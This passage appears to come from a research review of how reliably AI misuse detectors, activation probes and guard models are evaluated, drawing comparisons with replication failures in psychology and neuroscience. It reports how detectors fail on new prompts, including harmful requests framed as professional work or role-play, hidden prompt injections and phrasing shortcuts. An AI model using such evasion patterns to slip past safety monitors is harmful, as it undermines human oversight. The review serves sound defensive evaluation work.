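| 30 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 350 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 590 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Eighty examples were nearly enough for the first two tasks, while performance on the third was still improving at 590. This difference is mostly due to how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other synthetic kinds, while the equivalent figure for instruction following was 0.80. Within a single kind, about ten examples gave half of the possible improvement in all three tasks. A misuse detector may therefore need few examples if different forms of misuse produce similar activations, and many more if they don't.

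The counts slightly understate how much data the probes used. Checkervarty also needed 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations per task to decide when to stop training, which a team with only ten examples would not have.

A few training examples can be enough to build an accurate detector, but showing that it is accurate takes many test examples. In Checkervarty's test on 866 conversations, probes for harmful replies had an AUROC of 0.84 when trained on 30 examples and 0.89 when trained on 590. With a test set of only 30 harmful and 30 harmless replies, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.05, even if both probes were tested on the same replies and their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.5. That is about as large as the improvement itself, so a pilot study of that size would usually fail to detect it. Flint and colleagues recommend testing any promising classifier on a large set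 rather than discarding it just because it learned from few cases.

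## Replication records in psychology and neuroscience

Resampling experiments show how far small samples can mislead, but finding out how often they have misled people in practice requires repeating published studies on new participants. Psychologists and other social scientists have done this for hundreds of findings, and neuroscientists have run a similar check by drawing many small samples from very large datasets. In both fields, as in early detector research, samples were often small and positive results were easier to publish.

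### A hundred psychology studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications of 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Each team normally repeated the last experiment in an article and tested one key result. The teams used the original materials when available, asked the original authors to review the plan, and registered it publicly. The project reported every completed replication, whatever the outcome.

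Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and the original estimates accurate, about 89 replications should have reached significance. Only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, measured as a correlation (0 for no relationship, 1 for a perfect one), fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

The replications had average statistical power of 92%, but this figure assumes that the original effect sizes were right. A typical replication, with about 70 participants, had power of about 94% if the true correlation was 0.40, but only about 37% if it was 0.20. Many real but overstated effects would therefore have missed significance, so the 62 failed replications do not show that all 62 original findings were false.

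Findings with lower original p-values were more likely to replicate (correlation of −0.33), while the original team's experience and expertise had little relationship with replication (−0.07). Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), compared with a quarter in social psychology (14 of 55). One possible reason is that cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which raises statistical power in the same way as testing two detectors on the same prompts.

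### Claims from across the social sciences

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, ran a broader test as part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They re-tested 274 claims from 164 papers in fields from economics to education, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Every claim was a positive result backed by a statistical test. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used. Other researchers reviewed the teams' plans in advance.

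The replications reached significance in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims (55%), or for 49% of papers when each paper counts equally. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The share of variation that two measures have in common, which is the square of their correlation, fell by 82%.

These replications were much larger than the originals, with a median of 545 participants compared with 206. Their median statistical power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. But with 545 participants, the power to detect a true correlation of 0.10 is only about 65%, so some of the failed replications may have missed real effects.

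Success rates ranged from 43% of papers in economics to 63% in education, but education had only 13 papers and chance could easily explain the differences. The sample also leans towards studies that are practical to repeat, because cost and who was available affected which replications were started and finished. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Studies that are expensive to repeat may replicate more or less often.

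### What counts as a successful replication

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria for success, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The two projects have several criteria in common:

| Criterion | Open Science Collaboration | SCORE (papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original and replication data are significant when pooled | 68% | 75% |
| Replication team or reviewers judge that it replicated | 39% | 51% |
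| Replication is significant in the original direction | 36% | 49% |
| Original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 29% |

Pooling gives the most favourable result because it includes the original result and any selection bias in it. The last criterion is the only one where SCORE did worse than the 2015 project. SCORE's replications were larger, so their intervals were narrower and more likely to exclude an inflated original estimate. Even perfect original studies would not score 100% on this criterion, because their estimates have chance error too. For the 73 studies where the Open Science Collaboration could calculate an expected rate, that rate was 79% and the actual rate was 41%.

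The choice of criterion matters just as much for a detector. If a pilot study reports an AUROC of 0.92 and a re-test with 30 prompts per class gives 0.80, the re-test is far above chance and would count as a success by the significance criterion. This criterion suits social scientists because they often want to know whether an effect exists. A developer deciding whether to use the detector needs to know how accurate it is, and could consider the fall from 0.92 to 0.80 a failure.

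### How much of the decline selection explains

Neither project measured how much of the decline came from selection and how much, if any, came from changes in the participants, the setting or the quality of the work. The Open Science Collaboration noted that if selection explains all of it, the replications give the best estimates of the true effects.

The cut-off formula from earlier gives a rough idea. Suppose every true effect equals the typical replication result, every original study had the typical sample size, and journals published only significant results. The formula then predicts how large the published effects should be:

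| | Open Science Collaboration | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Typical original sample | 56 | 206 |
| Typical correlation on replication | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Predicted published correlation, from the significance filter alone | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Actual published correlation | 0.40 | 0.25 |

On these assumptions, the filter accounts for about 70% of the decline in the first project and about half in the second. The assumptions are crude, and more realistic ones can increase the filter's share. If the true correlation were zero for half of the 2008 findings and 0.40 for the other half, the replications would still average 0.20, but the predicted published figure would rise from 0.34 to 0.37.

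Selection probably explains some of the remainder too, because a single cut-off is its mildest form and researchers can also choose among many reasonable analyses. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a companion study in which at least five analysts independently re-analysed the data behind each of 100 papers. Only 34% of these analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion. A team that tried several analyses and kept the strongest result would have inflated it by more than the cut-off formula predicts.

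But selection can't explain everything. In SCORE, about 10% of papers had a replication that was significant in the opposite direction. Even if there were no true effect, chance error alone would produce this at most 2.5% of the time. In some cases, the replication must have differed from the original in a way that mattered, or one of the two must have had a flaw. For example, the population may have changed. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current president and the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice tests a slightly different claim.

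Selection's share of the failed replications is easier to estimate in genetics, where the cut-off is known. When Palmer and Pe'er corrected for selection, they found that it could account for nearly all the failures in genetics, as long as the new participants had similar ancestry to the original ones. Psychology has no comparison as reliable, so "at least half" is a reasonable estimate of selection's share there, but nobody has measured it directly.

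### Low statistical power in neuroscience

Before these projects reported, Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) argued in *Power failure* that most neuroscience studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. They took 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question, and used each pooled effect as an estimate of the true effect. The 730 studies in these meta-analyses had a median statistical power of 21%. At that power, the exaggeration ratio is about 2.2, so significant results would average more than twice the true effect.

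Statistical power varied widely around the median. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) re-analysed the same 730 studies and found several distinct groups. Power was extremely low in meta-analyses that had found no effect, and particularly low in studies that linked single candidate genes to a trait. It is therefore unjustified to distrust all of neuroscience, and the same caution applies to judging all detector studies by the weakest ones.

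In *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, Szucs and Ioannidis (2017) used a larger sample of 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The median published effect was 0.93 among significant results and 0.24 among non-significant ones. Part of that gap is real, since large effects reach significance more easily, but selecting noisy estimates by significance would produce the same pattern. In a *Correction* (2021), they reported median statistical power of 12% for small effects, 46% for medium ones and 78% for large ones.

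### Brain-wide association studies

The most detailed evidence on sample size comes from brain-wide association studies, which look for links between brain scans and traits such as cognitive ability or symptoms of mental illness. The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total to find out what studies of different sizes would report.

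"Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals" (Marek et al., 2022) estimated the true correlations between brain features and traits from the scans of 3,928 children. Across about 11 million pairings of one feature with one trait, the median correlation was 0.01. Only the top 1% exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16. Smaller published studies had often reported correlations above 0.2.

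The researchers then drew random samples of many sizes from the same children to imitate independent studies. With 25 people, a correlation could easily be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same population. With 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least double their value in the full sample. The chance that a correlation was significant in both of two equally large samples was about 5% with fewer than 500 people in each, and 25% with 1,964.

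Stricter significance tests made replication less likely. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% statistical power takes about 2,200 people at the usual 5% significance level, but 9,500 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of links tested.

These figures apply to one kind of study, and Marek and colleagues don't object to small samples in general. Studies that scan the same person repeatedly, or that measure the effect of a brain injury or a treatment, often look for much larger effects and can work with few participants.

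#### The dispute over prediction models

An activation probe combines thousands of measurements, so its closest counterpart in brain imaging is a multivariate model, which predicts a trait from many brain features at once. When Marek and colleagues tested multivariate models, the correlation between predicted and actual traits averaged 0.46 in the data used to build a model and 0.17 in separate data. They concluded that these models also need thousands of participants.

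Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that the 0.46 was not a valid estimate, because it came from testing models on the same people whose data had been used to train them. A flexible model scores well on its training data whether or not it has learned anything. When they shuffled the traits so that there was nothing to predict, the training-data correlation was still about 0.5. Cross-validation removed this inflation at every sample size.

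They then trained models on one of the same datasets, the Human Connectome Project, to predict age and five cognitive measures. Five of the six models replicated reliably with between 75 and 500 people when trained with the researchers' preferred algorithm, and three of the six did with the original algorithm. They also simulated publication bias, which inflated results by less than 10% in most cases with fewer than 500 people, because the effects were fairly large.

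Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied to this criticism by running Spisak's method on a larger and more varied dataset. It covered children scanned for 20 minutes each at 21 sites, whereas the Human Connectome Project had scanned young adults for an hour each at one site. Of 64 models, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. Accuracy for cognitive ability, the best-predicted trait, was about 40% lower than in the Human Connectome Project data.

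Spisak's team is right that the drop from 0.46 to 0.17 mostly reflects a faulty estimate that no careful study would report, and that the necessary sample depends on the size of the true effect. However, its six traits were unusually easy to predict and its dataset was unusually clean, so its sample sizes are a poor guide to other work. A later study, *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, used another type of scan and got results between those of the two sides, with 21 of 58 associations replicating from initial samples of up to 425 people. Those that explained more than about 5% of the variation typically needed fewer than 300 people.

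The researchers trained and tested separate models within each dataset, so the 40% drop does not come from a trained model failing on new people. It shows that the same method, applied to the same question, can be less accurate when the participants are more varied and the measurements are shorter. A detector team could see a similar drop when moving from tidy prompts to messy ones, even if it retrained the detector.

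Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues also doubted that cross-validation protects the published literature from inflated results. Published correlations from multivariate models mostly lie between 0.25 and 0.9 and fall as samples grow, which looks much more like testing on the training data than testing on separate data. In a competition to diagnose autism from brain scans, cross-validated results kept improving as teams spent more time on the data, but the models with the best results did worse on data the organisers had held back. Presumably the teams had kept adjusting their models until the results looked good.

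#### Cross-validation for single brain features

Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, tested whether cross-validation can also expose inflated results for single brain features. Using scans of 3,401 adults, they measured how well body-mass index explained variation in grey matter at five points in the brain. In the full sample, it explained between practically nothing and 3.6% of the variation, depending on the point. They then drew 500 random samples at each of many sizes.

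In samples of 25 people, the point with the strongest link explained an average of 9.1% of the variation instead of 3.6%, and the point with no link averaged 5.6%. A share of variation can't be negative, so chance errors in either direction push it up. This inflation isn't the winner's curse, because the researchers had fixed the five points before drawing the samples. The correlation for the strongest link ranged from −0.73 to 0.60 around a value of −0.19, but it had no such built-in inflation.

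AUROC is like the correlation in this respect, unless a team decides after the test which direction counts as harmful. The team can then reverse a worthless signal that scores 0.43 and report 0.57. With 20 prompts per class, a worthless signal averages about 0.57 if the team reverses it whenever it scores below 0.5.

With cross-validation, most of the results from samples of 25 were below zero, meaning that the fitted link predicted new people less accurately than a prediction that ignored body-mass index. The two strongest links began to predict reliably with 100 people, and a link that explained 0.5% of the variation needed 400. The point with no link never predicted reliably. Cross-validation therefore worked well as a warning against inflated results, but a bad score in a small sample didn't show that a link was absent, because even the strongest links failed in small samples. The test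 cases also came from the same dataset as the training cases, so the 100 and 400 aren't estimates of how many people a study needs for its result to hold in other datasets.

### Raising the effect by choosing who to test

Researchers can make results more replicable by choosing more varied participants, as well as by recruiting more of them. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, analysed 77,695 scans from 63 studies and found that effects were larger in studies whose participants varied more in age. They confirmed this by drawing samples from the UK Biobank. When they favoured the youngest and oldest people, the standardised effect of age on grey matter was 60% larger than when most people were near the middle of the age range. Fewer than 100 people were then enough for 80% replicability, instead of about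 200.

Repeated scans of the same people were less dependable. In one dataset, a second scan more than doubled the standardised effect of age. In another, follow-up scans often weakened the links between brain structure and traits such as cognitive ability, because the usual statistical models average changes within a person over time with differences between people, and the two didn't follow the same pattern.

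Choosing extreme cases is a legitimate way to find out whether brain and age are related, because it reduces the effect of noise without changing the biology, but it is a bad way to measure a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 when the harmful prompts are blatant requests for ransomware and 0.64 when they are ambiguous requests that could come from a security tester. A pilot study with only blatant requests reports 0.98, and one with half of each reports 0.81. The first result would replicate well with other blatant requests, but it would be far too high for traffic in which ambiguous requests are common.

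Kang and colleagues note that researchers can weight the results afterwards to match the full population. A detector team could do the same if it knew how common each kind of request was.

### A literature without average inflation

Clinical research provides a counter-example. da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, found 89 studies of medical treatments, each cited more than 2,000 times, and searched for later work that tested the same treatment for the same condition. They found a suitable replication for 24. By their main criterion, 20 of the 24 replicated (83%). The original effects were on average 1.03 times as large as the later ones, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.21. Other methods of calculation gave ratios of up to 1.14, none significantly above 1.

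Several features of these highly cited trials probably protected them from the winner's curse, which might otherwise have affected them badly because striking results attract citations. They were fairly large, with a median of 332 patients, and most were randomised. Clinical trials also usually name a primary outcome in advance, and many countries require researchers to register the plan, which leaves less room to pick the best result afterwards.

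The 83% rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Nearly three-quarters of the studies had no suitable replication, so it is unknown whether their results would have held up. The main criterion was also lenient, since it required only that the intervals overlap and that the replication be significant if the original was. Of the 24 replications, 17 were meta-analyses, and many of these included the original study. When da Costa and colleagues recalculated the results without that overlap where they could, the rate was still 79%.

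An average ratio near 1 can also hide large errors in both directions. In one early trial of a melanoma drug, tumours shrank in 81% of patients, but in a larger trial the figure was 48%. An early trial of another cancer drug found a response rate of 13%, and later work found 27%. These were small early-stage trials, the closest thing in medicine to a pilot study. The seven such trials in the sample showed almost no inflation on average (a ratio of 1.01), but the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.57, which is too wide to show whether such trials tend to inflate results.

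The clinical record is consistent with the theory of selection, but it shows that results don't always decline on re-testing and that it would be a mistake to apply psychology's rate of decline to every published result.

### From participants to prompts

The psychology and neuroscience figures can't be applied directly to misuse detectors, partly because detectors look for much larger effects. A correlation can be converted into a rough AUROC if there are two equally large groups whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread:

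$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations.

| Effect | Correlation | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-wide association, lower limit of the top 1% | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| SCORE, replications | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| SCORE, original studies | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Open Science Collaboration, replications | 0.20 | 0.61 |
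| Open Science Collaboration, original studies | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| A good misuse detector | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.10 with 80% statistical power takes about 780 people. Ten harmful and ten harmless prompts are usually enough to show that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 beats chance. A detector study is therefore less likely than a typical psychology study to miss a real effect, and a good detector's measured accuracy has less room for inflation. This advantage disappears when researchers compare good detectors with each other. The gap between an AUROC of 0.90 and one of 0.92 is about 0.17 standard deviations, less than what psychologists call a small effect.

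Prompts are also much cheaper than participants. An hour of brain scanning costs about $1,000, so scanning 500 people for an hour each costs around half a million dollars before analysis. A team can run a detector on 500 prompts for a tiny fraction of that. Collecting realistic harmful prompts and having experts label the ambiguous ones is more expensive, but cost, the best justification for small samples in neuroscience, still doesn't justify them in most detector studies. The drawback of low costs is that a team can test far more versions of a detector on the same prompts than a psychologist could run experiments, because each extra version costs almost nothing.

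Psychology studies and tests of misuse detectors differ most in how researchers obtain their samples. Marek and colleagues drew their small samples at random from a defined group of children, so the error shrank predictably as the samples grew. Participants in psychology studies are often volunteers or students, but each is a real, separate person. Researchers who test detectors often write harmful prompts themselves, generate them with a language model or copy them from a public dataset, and many prompts share a template. Such a collection isn't a random sample of the requests that attackers send, and adding more prompts from the same source doesn't make it one. A detector's results could therefore fall further on new prompts than the psychology record suggests, even if selection inflated the original results less.

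Tyner and colleagues point out that a study and its replication can agree and both be wrong if they share the same flaw. Similarly, a detector that relies on a shortcut such as prompt length will do well on every new sample from the same dataset, however large, and only prompts from a different source can expose the shortcut.

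## Tests of misuse detectors on new prompts

Several teams have tested misuse detectors on prompts from sources not used in training, and most of the detectors did far worse on these prompts. The largest of these tests used tens of thousands of prompts, so they can also show whether accuracy falls even when the original sample was large.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into one set of 105,034 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful prompts include direct requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email). The harmless ones include ordinary questions and office emails.

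Fomin trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. With cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.996. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the AUROC on their 48,904 new prompts was 0.997. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, where each dataset in turn is left out of training and used as the test set, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other language models, the equivalent drop was between 0.08 and 0.165.

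The six datasets with official test sets show how uneven the fall was:

| Dataset | Fresh test prompts | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
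| Enron (office emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (injections) | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Deepset's fall is within chance error, because its test set has only 116 prompts. The four large falls are not.

Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so identifying the dataset is enough to determine the label. A probe could learn that office emails are harmless and password games are harmful without learning much about harm in general. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations was right 89% of the time. Recognizing datasets can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

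Part of the gap may come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. The 0.912 AUROC pools scores from separately trained probes, so it falls if one probe's scores run higher than another's, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures have a similar weakness because they use a fixed threshold. But a developer would face the same problem in practice, because it could not adjust the threshold for attacks it had not yet seen.

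The 95% interval around the 0.912 is very narrow (0.911 to 0.915), but it applies only to these datasets. On the six datasets with only harmful prompts, the detection rate ranged from 43% to 99%. These six contain 23,120 prompts in total, but for predicting performance on a new source, they are a sample of six. If they were a random draw from all sources of harmful prompts, the average detection rate of 73% would have a 95% interval from about 51% to 95%, and more prompts from the same six datasets would hardly narrow it.

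Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overstate accuracy if the training data contains a dataset similar to the one left out. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both sets of direct harmful requests. When Fomin left out one at a time, the average accuracy on them was 71%. When he left out both together, it was 45%.

#### Looking for the shortcuts

To find out which shortcuts the probes used, Fomin trained a classifier on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. Let $w_j$ be the weight that the full classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing from the training data. The feature's retention is

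$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

the smallest share of its weight that it keeps. A real sign of harm should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was missing. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and moving it to 0.3 or 0.7 changes the count to 7 or 28.

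Removing all 14 features lowered the AUROC by only about 0.001, because other features made up for them. So these shortcuts don't explain the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim they do. He also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better, such as giving small datasets more weight. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had somewhat more success by appending an instruction to classify the user's text and probing the activations after it. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, this raised the average AUROC by 0.04 for a Llama model and 0.03 for a Gemma model, but by less than 0.01 for a Qwen model that already did well. Asking for the label "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the benefit came mostly from asking for a classification at all. Averages over datasets can be misleading, however.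 An instruction to read the message carefully left the Llama average almost unchanged because gains on some datasets offset a fall from 0.83 to 0.63 on Mosscap.

### Phrasing mistaken for harm

Wang and colleagues trained probes for each of seven language models to separate one of two sets of harmful prompts from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But the same probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

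Thresholds that were too high for the new prompts may not be the only reason for rates this low, because the probes also flagged 5% to 21% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a dataset also new to the probes. In 9 of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged Dolly's harmless prompts more often than HarmBench's harmful ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

A likely reason is that both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe could therefore do very well on its own datasets by flagging questions.

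Three further experiments support the view that phrasing and vocabulary drive the scores. In one, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On prompts from the training datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A detector can therefore score highly on these datasets without using a language model's activations.

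In another test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The replacement words were supposed to look or sound like the originals, which made some of the rewrites odd, so ordinary harmless requests would probably cause fewer false alarms. Even so, it is hard to see why a probe that detected harm would classify the prompts differently when only their phrasing changed.

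Individual words also triggered false alarms. The detectors flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

When the researchers asked three of the language models whether each new prompt was harmful, the models judged at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts harmful and at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts harmless. The models could evidently tell the two kinds apart, so the prompts weren't inherently difficult to classify, but probes trained on one pair of datasets did not detect the difference.

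### Matched harmless cases

The harmless half of a test set can make a detector look good even if the harmful half is realistic. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that monitor an AI agent for prompt injections. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. A simple classifier given only seven numbers about each moment, such as the number of earlier messages and the length of the latest text, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for probes that read the activations.

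Kale and Vishwanath built harmless cases that match each attack more closely. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tried harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples, and with some attacks in plain text among the harmful ones. The table gives the median share flagged across six language models, at the default threshold:

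| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new training data removed most of the false alarms while barely reducing the number of detections. The researchers also changed the type of classifier, but that explains little of the improvement on look-alikes, since the new classifier still flagged 95% of them when trained on the standard data.

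The choice of which harmless examples were added mattered a great deal, and each kind of matched case mainly removed the shortcut it was designed to remove. Adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Adding twins cut false alarms on look-alikes only from 96% to 89%.

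The repair only partly carried over to applications absent from training. False alarms stayed low, but the new probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, partly because its scores were lower overall. When Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of the new application's normal traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the new probe. A threshold that strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so the standard probe's shortcut caused far fewer false alarms. Whether matched training helps in a new application therefore depends on how the developer sets the threshold.

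### Guard models and newly written attacks

Guard models are trained on far more data than most probes, but they can fail on new prompts too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as professional work, such as academic research or a corporate security assessment. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

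These two figures aren't quite comparable. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, against only 10 of the new ones, so a guard model that seldom flags anything looks much better on the public set. Young also gives each model's detection rate over all 935 harmful prompts, which makes it possible to work out the rate on each set. The ranges below allow for not knowing how many of the ten harmless new prompts a model got right. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445, but its accuracy figures fit 935 harmful and 510 harmless ones.)

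| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

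The drops in accuracy for the three most accurate models are real. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy also halved, but almost entirely because the two sets had different mixes of prompts. Its detection rate was low on both sets and hardly changed.

Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against unfamiliar attacks, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Granite-Guardian did detect more of the new attacks, but it also flagged 34% of harmless prompts overall, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. Any detector catches more attacks if it flags more prompts of every kind, so a fair comparison would set both to the same false-alarm rate.

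It isn't clear why the better models did so badly on the new prompts. Their developers may have trained them on the public datasets, which Young considers possible but can't prove. Young also wrote the new prompts with evasion in mind, so they may be harder for any detector. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one new prompt, somebody who claims to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing the vendor database, and a guard model that passes this request is not obviously wrong.

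### Reworded requests and simple baselines

A fall in accuracy is easier to interpret if simpler detectors are tested on the same prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 ways of detecting harm from activations, across 15 language models. Several were versions of Latent Guard, a published method that checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or the average for 100 harmless ones. Latent Guard was proposed in the hope that a model's activations might distinguish harmful prompts even when the model fails to refuse them.

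On 600 prompts from familiar sources, the activation-based detectors all had AUROCs of at least 0.998. The next test used 2,248 prompts reworded to suggest the wrong answer. Some were harmful requests with a persuasive justification or framed as role-play, and others were harmless requests with one or two violent-sounding words.

The researchers also treated each model's own refusals as a detector. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare fairly, they set every other detector's threshold so that the detector flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

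| Detector | AUROC on reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, 100 training prompts per class | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, 2,000 per class | 0.65 | 24% |
| Word-frequency classifier, 2,000 per class | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, 2,000 per class | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe, 2,000 per class | 0.81 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a guard model) | 0.81 | 40% |
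| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |

Latent Guard did worse than a classifier that uses only word frequencies. A much larger training set hardly helped, so the problem wasn't a shortage of examples. The linear probe did better than Latent Guard but caught no more than the refusals did. Its one clear advantage over the sentence-embedding classifier was that it handled persuasive justifications better.

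All the activation-based results in the table use activations from the end of the user's text. Moving Latent Guard to the last token before the reply raised the share of harmful prompts it caught to 44%, well above the share the model refused. But at that position, its scores closely tracked whether the model was about to refuse. Such a monitor adds little where a developer most needs it, on requests the model is fully willing to answer. Some of the lead over the refusal rate also arose because the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

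Mishra and colleagues list several earlier tests with similar results. For example, the AUROC of Schwarz's probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless prompts covered the same topics.

### Could small samples explain these falls?

Chance could have raised any of these results on familiar prompts or lowered them on new ones, so the table compares each drop with its chance error. For Wang and colleagues, it uses the smallest of the 14 drops on HarmBench and a test set of 200 prompts, the size their percentages imply. For Kale and Vishwanath, it assumes 100 attacks and 100 distinct clean twins.

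| Study | Familiar prompts | New prompts | Standard error of the fall | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | AUROC 0.997 | AUROC 0.912 | 0.001 | 90 |
| Mishra and colleagues, Latent Guard | AUROC 0.998 | AUROC 0.62 | 0.013 | 29 |
| Wang and colleagues | 99.6% | 30.5% | 3.3 points | 21 |
| Young, Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 4.0 points | 14 |
| Kale and Vishwanath, standard probe | AUROC 0.99 | AUROC 0.87 | 0.03 | 4.5 |

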